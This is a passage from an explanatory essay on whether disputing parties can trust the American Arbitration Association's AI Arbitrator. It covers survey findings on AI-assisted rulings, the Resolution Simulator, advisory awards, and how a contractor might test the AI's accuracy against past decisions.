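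ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* describes a more recent experiment, in which researchers in Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group was told how the AI worked, another was told how it had reached its recommendation, and a third got no explanation. On a seven-point scale, explanations raised average confidence that the process was reliable from 2.82 to 4.22 and emotional trust from 2.72 to 3.60. Intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 among people told how the AI worked, and to 4.33 among those told how it had reached its recommendation.

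These are large changes, but they don't amount to strong trust. Even with an explanation, emotional trust stayed below the midpoint (4, if the scale runs from 1 to 7), and people still leaned towards appealing. The published results don't include a group that lost before a human judge working alone, so it is unclear how much of the remaining distrust came from the AI and how much from losing.

Feeling respected accounted for 61–72% of the link between explanations and trust, according to ResponseSource. The AAA's feedback stage might build trust in the same way if the arbitrator answered the parties' comments. A subcontractor who corrects the timeline and gets no reply may feel worse than one who was never asked for comments.

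It is harder to predict how much the human arbitrator's signature helps. Barysė and Sarel (2024), in *Algorithms in the Court*, surveyed people about four stages at which a judge might rely on an algorithm. Respondents generally thought this was fairer for gathering information than for analysing it or choosing the decision. In an AI-led case the AI does all of these before the arbitrator reviews the draft, so some parties may still object to the procedure even though a person makes the final decision. However, the survey was about courts, where parties cannot choose their judge, whereas the warehouse companies would have agreed to the AI.

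Trust also matters after the award, when the loser has to pay. White & Case and Queen Mary University of London found that most private companies that lose an arbitration pay voluntarily. If losers in AI-led cases pay less readily, more winners will have to go to court to collect, which will make a cheap award worth less.

### What the Resolution Simulator can show

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) addresses parties' reluctance mainly through its Resolution Simulator, which lets them try the AI without risk. Dechert expected it to open in June 2026. The user uploads documents and arguments from a documents-only commercial or construction dispute, comments on the AI's work, and receives a simulated decision with reasons. The AAA suggests using the simulator to plan a negotiation, prepare a client for bad news, or decide whether to settle or mediate. According to Quinn Emanuel, the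 AAA also hopes it will ease scepticism before parties commit to the AI in a live dispute.

The result of a simulation depends heavily on what the user puts in. The subcontractor would upload its timesheets and the email telling its crew to go ahead, and might see a decision for $48,000. The contractor would upload the clause requiring written approval, and might see a decision that it owes nothing. Both would be impressed with the AI, but the actual decision would disappoint one of them. A careful lawyer would add any available documents and arguments that best support the other side before taking the result seriously.

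However, careful simulations could reduce the number of AI-led cases. Suppose both companies include all the evidence, and both simulations show the subcontractor winning a net $41,000. The contractor then has good reason to refuse the AI and hope that a human arbitrator sees the dispute differently. It might also offer $35,000 to settle, which would be a good result for everyone but wouldn't add an AI-led case. One-sided simulations could bring in more cases, because both companies would expect to win. The AAA therefore shouldn't judge the simulator by how many users go on to arbitrate.

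The simulator also leaves out the human arbitrator, so it can show a company how the AI reasons about a contract, but not whether the arbitrator reviewing the AI's draft would open the repair invoice.

### Earning trust

An advisory award is a better trial of the whole procedure, since both companies take part and a human arbitrator reviews the draft. Two companies with regular small disputes could start with one or two advisory awards and move to binding ones if they liked the results. However, the loser can ignore an advisory award, and the winner then has to start again. The AAA could publish how often parties voluntarily follow advisory awards, which would be better evidence of trust than an opinion survey.

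The AAA also names its panel of arbitrators. A lawyer who recognises a respected construction arbitrator on the product page may feel safer opting in, and can look up that person's career. But the AI selects the arbitrator, and a good career doesn't show how carefully someone checks the AI's draft for a small fee.

Checking the summaries gives a party direct evidence only of whether the AI has understood the documents. A subcontractor who finds five accurate summaries may wrongly assume that the legal analysis is equally good.

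All of these measures can increase trust without making any award more accurate. Trust is deserved only if the awards are good enough. The Dublin participants trusted an AI-assisted ruling more after an explanation, but they could not check whether the ruling was right, and a fluent explanation of a wrong ruling might have raised their trust just as much. Conversely, companies that refuse the AI out of general unease may be choosing the less reliable procedure.

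The AAA is right to hold its AI Arbitrator to the standard of doing as well as people, but parties can't tell whether it meets that standard until the AAA publishes accuracy results.

A large contractor could test the AI on 20 small disputes that human arbitrators have already decided, if its confidentiality obligations and the AAA's terms allow it. It would upload both sides' papers to the simulator without the awards and compare the results. If the AI picked the same winner in 17 of the 20, the true rate of agreement would probably lie between 62% and 97%. That range is too wide to prove that the AI is as good as an arbitrator, and the arbitrators may have been wrong in some of the cases. But the contractor's lawyers would learn more about whether to trust the AI by closely reading the three cases where it disagreed than by watching a demonstration. Its subcontractors, with one dispute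 every few years, have too few cases to run such a test and must rely on what the AAA publishes.
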